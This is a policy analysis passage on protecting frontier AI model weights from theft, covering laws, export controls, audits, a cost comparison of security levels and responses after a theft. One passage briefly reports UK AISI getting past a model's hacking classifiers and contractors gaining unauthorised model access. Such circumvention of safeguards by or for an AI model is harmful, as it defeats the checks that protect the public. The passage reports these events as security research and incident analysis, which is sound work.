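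Its rules on reporting theft are weak. A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so if spies stole a model, the developer might not have to report it until somebody was hurt. The EU Code requires signatories to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days. Anthropic's proposed US law would require developers to report a theft within 15 days, even if it harmed nobody. Early reporting matters for both goals because governments need time to prepare defences and to judge how much a rival has gained.

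New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 treated theft of weights as a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of mass harm. The governor signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The signed act gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027, and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028.

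None of these laws is designed to preserve an American or European lead. If a theft helped China catch up, the laws would cover it only as a breach of security or a cause of other harm.

### Export controls on weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion rule, the first American export control written for model weights. It would have required a licence to send most countries the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from the United States and 18 allies. It did not cover published weights, or closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model.

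The Commerce Department justified the rule as a way to keep adversaries from using advanced AI for weapons, cyber operations and repression, which is the goal of preventing state weaponization. But the rule also restricted exports of AI chips, and its supporters hoped it would keep the most advanced AI development in the United States and allied countries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with countries it treated as second-tier.

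The June 2026 order applied only to Anthropic. It required a licence before any foreign person could use two of the company's models, even if the weights never left the United States, and it led Anthropic to switch both models off. The order was stricter than the 2025 rule in one respect, because it also restricted access to models on the developer's own servers.

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

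| Measure | Whom it aims to stop | Status | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers | In use since 2025 | The duty to protect them ends |
| California's SB 53 | Internal or external parties | In force since January 2026 | It covers only unreleased weights |
| US AI Diffusion rule | Foreign recipients outside trusted companies and countries | The Commerce Department announced its withdrawal in May 2025 | Exempt |
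| China's draft controls | Unlicensed foreign recipients | Proposed in October 2026 | Exempt if already public, with simpler licences for open-source exports |

All four place few restrictions on weights once a developer has published them. This makes sense for security rules, since weights that anyone can download don't need protecting from theft, but it means the four cannot achieve the misuse goal alone. A developer could guard a dangerous model perfectly for six months and then publish its weights. The Chinese draft might do more for that goal if the government used its licences to delay especially dangerous open-weight releases, though its stated plan is to simplify open-source licences.

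Export controls also do little to prevent theft, because a spy is already breaking the law. They help against theft mainly by limiting how many companies abroad lawfully hold a copy of the weights, which would serve both goals.

### Who checks compliance

Developers still do most of the checking themselves. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether the results were good. Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that meets the automated-research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public version. Its oversight trust can also ask for a review. At least 200 employees see the full reports, and staff can report breaches anonymously.

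Google promises less. The GovAI commentary notes that Google's policy does not specify when outside experts would get involved, what they would see, or who can block a release. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could make it harder for one developer to fall behind the others on security, but it would be judging the companies that founded it.

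Governments have stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the AI Act up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for any company the law treats as large. Paying a fine that size might cost a company less than improving its security.

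Enforcement is also hard when the duty is vague. An Illinois auditor could catch a company that promised SL3 and failed to deliver it, but would have much less to test if the company had promised only "appropriate" protection. Outside assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, well short of the SL4 that Anthropic recommends for the most dangerous models, but regulators cannot enforce a recommendation.

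Anthropic's proposed law would require more direct tests of defences. Developers would have to carry out regular simulated attacks on their weights, algorithmic secrets and staff controls, and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them. Fines for breaking key rules would rise with global revenue. Anthropic justifies these duties partly by the threat from "sophisticated state actors", but the security programme it proposes need only be robust to "external and insider threats" and proportionate to the damage a theft could do. A regulator would still have to decide whether this standard meant stopping a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

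## How should a model that raises both concerns be handled?

A general model can guide a beginner through a weapons project, help a state break into networks, and do research for a rival AI company. These abilities all come from the same weights, so anyone who steals the weights gets all of them. A developer can set different rules for different customers, but it has to protect every copy of the weights against whichever thief would do the most harm.

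### Why the concerns meet in one file

The abilities are hard to separate because they draw on the same skills. A model that programs well will usually be good at finding flaws in programs and at writing the code that trains other models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes a similar point about biology, where the abilities that speed up drug discovery also make dangerous viruses cheaper to develop. A developer could weaken a model's knowledge of biology by leaving data out of its training, though this would make the model less useful for medicine. Developers are unlikely to do the same with programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

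In June 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. It gave Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards switched off, to a few trusted partners, starting with organizations that defend critical software. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, separate programs that screen for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry, distillation or building frontier AI models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead.

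The classifiers greatly limit what a customer can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser, with some of its defences removed, into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 percent of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 percent. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, because the classifiers catch nearly all of them. In another hacking test, they flagged 407 of 410 runs. A thief who stole the weights would not be subject to the classifiers and could expect a success rate close to 88.4 percent.

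The biology results show a similar gap between customers and thieves. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to six pairs, each a biologist and an expert in using AI, and asked them to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. The pairs had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six pairs are too few to prove much, but the result suggests the model can replace some specialist knowledge. Anthropic wrote that a determined and well-resourced state "could have a significant chance" of getting these abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. In June, it did not think such states were making this a priority.

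Limits on access do fail. UK AISI found a way past Fable 5's hacking safeguards for single questions within a few hours, and for some longer tasks after about two more days. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a failure that lasted eleven months. But the developer can repair such failures, whereas it cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights. Anthropic contained the April breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

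Mythos and Fable barely appear among the misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which suggests that limits on access help. The evidence is modest because the cases go back to December 2025 and the public could not use Fable 5 until June.

Anthropic has gone further with a model it calls Model 2, which it has no plans to release. Its staff use the model heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blogger's commentary by thezvi (2026), gives results from a test of diagnosing problems that had come up in Anthropic's own work. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, while Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85. On a general index of ability, Model 2 was only about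 a month of progress ahead.

Model 2 has not been released, so customers can't misuse it and rivals can't distil it. But its weights are at least as attractive to thieves as they would be after a release, because outsiders have no other way to get the model. Heavy internal use also requires keeping working copies on running servers. Anthropic's August report covered Model 2, but the company's security still did not aim to protect against determined states, which thezvi criticizes, arguing that a theft of this model would be extremely bad.

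### Four rules a developer could follow

The most cautious rule is to protect a model to the level that its most demanding goal requires. Greenblatt's two-year standard is one version. Another, proposed in a comment on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety work has to achieve, is to require at least SL5 once AI makes AI capabilities research more than five times faster. SL5 would also keep out criminals. It would cost billions of dollars and slow research, but the main problem is that no developer has SL5, so a company that followed this rule strictly could not keep such a model until it reached that level.

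A developer could instead meet the misuse goal now and the state goal by a set date. Anthropic comes closest to this, with ASL-3 today and a roadmap of larger improvements, many of them due by July 2027. In October, Anthropic (2026) added goals for the security of the platforms it runs on and the physical security of its data centres. This approach starts the slowest work early without stopping research, but little happens if the date slips. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments", and a model that automates research could be built before the protection is ready. In the meantime, a state could steal the weights and then lose them to criminals. The approach would be stronger if the developer tied protection to a model's abilities as well as to dates, for example by promising not to run any model above a certain score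 on servers below SL4.

A developer could also limit the model until security is strong enough, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) proposed. The only sure way to prevent a model's theft is not to train it. The main weakness of limiting a model is that other developers may carry on, which is why Anthropic later dropped the implied promise to pause.

A pause can also defeat the purpose of protecting a lead. In the earlier illustration of automated research, state-level security preserved about three months of lead on average. If the developer paused for longer than that while the rival continued, it would lose more of its lead by waiting than it could expect to lose to theft. A pause can still help against misuse, because it delays the date when anyone can steal the dangerous model, and defenders can use that time.

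Smaller limits are less disruptive. A developer could serve the model from one cloud company instead of three, so that there are fewer copies to steal. It could also run its best model on a single isolated cluster and give most staff a weaker one, though this would hamper a company that relies on a model as heavily as Anthropic relies on Model 2. Banning staff from using a model while leaving its weights on the same servers would achieve much less, because the weights could be stolen whether or not staff were using the model.

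The last rule is to accept that states will steal weights and to spend the money on defences. The critic who doubted Greenblatt's standard leaned towards this rule, thinking that strong enough security would practically shut a developer down, but was not hopeful about it either, because companies would have to admit that their protections would probably fail. Google makes a related argument about hacking, where defenders can fix flaws. The rule suits harms that defenders can reduce quickly. It is less suited to new diseases, because defences against them can take years to build, and it does nothing to protect a lead, because patching flaws does not take research ability away from a rival.

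### A worked comparison of three models

A developer can choose between these rules by comparing what each step up in security would save with what it would cost. The developer first lists the potential thieves and estimates how likely each is to succeed at each security level. The numbers in this comparison are invented for illustration, and each probability covers the whole period in which a theft would matter.

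| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists or criminals steal the weights directly | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| A state steals the weights | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Terrorists or criminals get them by either route | 13.0% | 6.1% | 2.4% |

The bottom row comes from the onward-transfer formula, with a 14 percent chance that weights stolen by a state reach terrorists or criminals.

The next task is to put a value on the harm. Consider three imaginary models, each with one dangerous ability:

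- **Model A** helps novices make biological weapons. If terrorists or criminals got it, the chance of a pandemic costing $10 trillion would rise by half a percentage point, for an expected harm of $50 billion. A state with its own laboratories would gain little, so the harm from a state's own use is $1 billion.
- **Model B** is very good at hacking. Criminals would do $10 billion of damage with it before open-weight models caught up, and a state would do $2 billion more than it could have done anyway.
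- **Model C** automates AI research. A gang without thousands of chips could not use it for that, but a rival state would gain months of progress, which the developer's country values at $60 billion.

Suppose that moving from SL3 to SL4 costs $2 billion and moving from SL4 to SL5 costs another $10 billion, including the value of lost research. To calculate what each step saves, we multiply the drop in each risk's probability by the harm it would cause, then add the results. For Model A, moving to SL4 cuts the chance that terrorists or criminals get the weights by 6.9 percentage points and the chance of theft by a state by 30 points. That saves 0.069 × $50 billion plus 0.30 × $1 billion, or about $3.7 billion.

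| | Model A: weapons help | Model B: hacking | Model C: AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by moving from SL3 to SL4 (costs $2 billion) | $3.7 billion | $1.3 billion | $18 billion |
| Saved by moving from SL4 to SL5 (costs $10 billion) | $2.1 billion | $0.8 billion | $12 billion |
| Best level | SL4 | SL3 | SL5 |

Model A needs SL4 because a state might pass it on, even though the state itself could do little with it. If the chance of onward transfer were below about 1.4 percent, SL3 would be enough. The level needed depends just as much on how far a leak would raise the chance of an attack. SL3 would also be enough if the increase were less than about a quarter of a percentage point, and SL5 would be justified if it were more than about 2.6 points.

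Nobody can estimate such chances that precisely. thezvi reports the ranges Anthropic used for new biological weapons made by well-resourced groups. Anthropic put the chance that a given group attempts one at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that the attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon or accidentally releases it at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group, a 400-fold range, and thezvi thinks several of the figures are too low for large states. The estimates that justify SL3 and SL5 for Model A differ only about tenfold. A developer could therefore defend any of the three levels by choosing its estimate, which is a good reason for somebody else to check the choice.

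For Model B, the cheapest protection is to fix flaws faster. At SL3, the expected loss is about $2.5 billion. If spending $500 million on finding and fixing flaws halved the damage an attacker could do, it would save about $1.25 billion, nearly as much as SL4 saves for $2 billion. Fixing flaws would also help against hackers who use open-weight models. SL4 becomes the better choice if a state could do more than about $4.4 billion of extra damage. NotPetya cost $10 billion, so a 44 percent chance of one more attack on that scale would reach that threshold. A model that could find a weakness in widely used encryption might be worth far more than that to a state.

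SL5 is worthwhile for Model C only if the lead is worth more than $50 billion. At $30 billion, SL4 would be the best choice. The lead would be worth less if the rival had few chips, or if an informant had already given the rival most of the methods. The arithmetic cannot settle whether a lead makes the world safer. People who doubt that it does would put the figure lower still, and somebody who gave the lead no value would see no reason to protect this imaginary model beyond SL3.

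Real models combine these abilities, and a developer pays for security only once. Suppose the lead is worth $40 billion. Moving Model C from SL4 to SL5 would then save $8 billion, which is less than the move would cost. But if the same weights also had the abilities of Models A and B, the total savings would be nearly $11 billion, and SL5 would be worth the cost. A developer that considers each goal separately and adopts the highest level any of them requires can therefore choose too little protection for a general model.

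A small chance of a catastrophe can also have the same expected value as a certain but modest loss. A government that could not tolerate a pandemic might therefore first set a ceiling on the chance of a leak, then compare expected values only to choose among the security levels that meet it.

### Why a company may underinvest against states

A company weighing the costs and savings of security will count mainly its own losses. Suppose the theft of Model C would cost its country $60 billion, including $15 billion in sales lost by its developer. Moving from SL4 to SL5 would cost $10 billion and save the country $12 billion, but it would save the company only $3 billion, so the company would not do it. The company would still pay $2 billion for SL4, which would save it $4.5 billion.

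Companies also have less reason to fear theft by a state than misuse by criminals. A pandemic or a large cyberattack traced to a stolen model would bring lawsuits and new laws. An intelligence service would probably keep its theft secret, so the developer might never learn of it, and customers and investors would not know to punish the developer.

The argument applies to misuse too, since no company could pay for a $10 trillion pandemic. But most of the measures that stop criminals also protect a company from ransomware and industrial spying, so it already has reasons to buy them. The company gets fewer everyday benefits from radio shielding or from having two people present at all times.

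In this example, the government could pay the missing $7 billion and the rest of the country would gain $9 billion. It should not subsidize SL3, which developers have good reason to pay for themselves. *AI Security Priorities* similarly proposes public investment in measures that companies cannot justify commercially. In return for a subsidy, the government could require inspections and have several developers share the secure buildings it helped pay for.

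### Dividing the work

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They also interviewed experts and sketched four approaches to enforcing AI security.

| Arrangement | Who is in charge | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
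|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A new government institute, under a new law | High | High | Heavy |
| Approval for government use | Agencies that buy AI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A group run mainly by companies | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are the researchers' judgement, since nobody has tried any of the first three on frontier developers. They expect only mandatory standards to be strict enough to enforce protection against states. Mitch and colleagues say the choice of arrangement depends mainly on how dangerous a government thinks AI could become. A mixture might work best for a model that raises both concerns. Industry certification could cover SL3, which most developers have their own reasons to want, and the law could require stronger protection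 for the few models that a state would most want to steal.

The government should decide which attackers a model has to withstand, because it knows more about what foreign intelligence services are doing and the public would suffer most of the harm. Developers should supply the evidence about what the model can do. Anthropic proposes a law covering developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. The proposal's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from storing a model, so it would cover a model that is never sold, such as Model 2.

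Governments and developers also each have information the other needs. A government may know that a foreign service has rigged a piece of equipment or is trying to recruit a developer's staff. A developer knows about failed break-ins and the abilities of its unreleased models. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked better sharing of such information second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Sharing carries some risk, since a warning can reveal how the government learned of a threat, and a spy inside the company might read it. To limit this risk, the government could give security clearances to a few staff at each developer and tell them what to fix without always explaining why. Mitch and colleagues also suggest opening government vetting programmes to AI companies, which would help catch planted agents that private background checks miss.

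Outside reviewers can be useful even when the company invites them. METR, which had seen some non-public material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. But that review tested an argument about risk, and testing defences takes different skills. Private specialists can imitate a criminal gang well enough to check SL3, but not the best intelligence services, so checks on SL4 and SL5 need government teams, which Mitch and colleagues include in their mandatory option. Foreign customers may not like an American agency probing the servers that hold their data, so the tests should be limited to the systems that hold weights.

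Auditors can have conflicts of interest too. *AI Security Priorities* recommends more security tests and audits, and three of the researchers behind it work for Irregular, a company that sells both to AI developers. The agenda discloses this conflict, and reviewers without a financial interest checked its recommendations. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere chose the priorities, which also reduces the risk of bias, although some of them would have to undergo such audits and others might sell them.

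### What should happen after a theft

A developer that discovers a theft should first block the route the thief used and work out which files were taken. It should assume the intruder may still be inside, and keep newer models off the affected systems until it has checked those systems. It should tell the government within days, even if it is unsure what the thief took.

Unlike most victims of theft, the developer still has a copy of what was stolen, so it can run the model without safeguards and measure what the thief can now do. If the model finds flaws in a particular kind of industrial software, the developer can use it to find as many as possible and report them to the software's makers before the thief attacks. If the model helps with pathogens, the government can tell companies that sell synthetic DNA which orders to watch for.

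The rest of the response depends on the thief. If a criminal group has the weights, police may be able to seize its servers, and a public warning may do more good than harm because many possible victims need to prepare. If a state has them, the government may prefer to keep quiet at first while it learns how the theft happened. It could tighten chip controls to limit how many copies the state can run. It could also give the state a reason to guard the weights by warning it privately that it will be held responsible if they reach terrorists.

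Such a warning works better if the government has decided in advance what it would do. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by states as the most important item on its list, and ranks incident response plans third for cost-effectiveness. A government that waited for the first theft would have to agree on a response while the rival was using the model.

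The developer should keep guarding its remaining copies after a state has stolen one. The lead the weights protected is gone, but criminals and terrorists still do not have the model unless the state passes it on or loses it.
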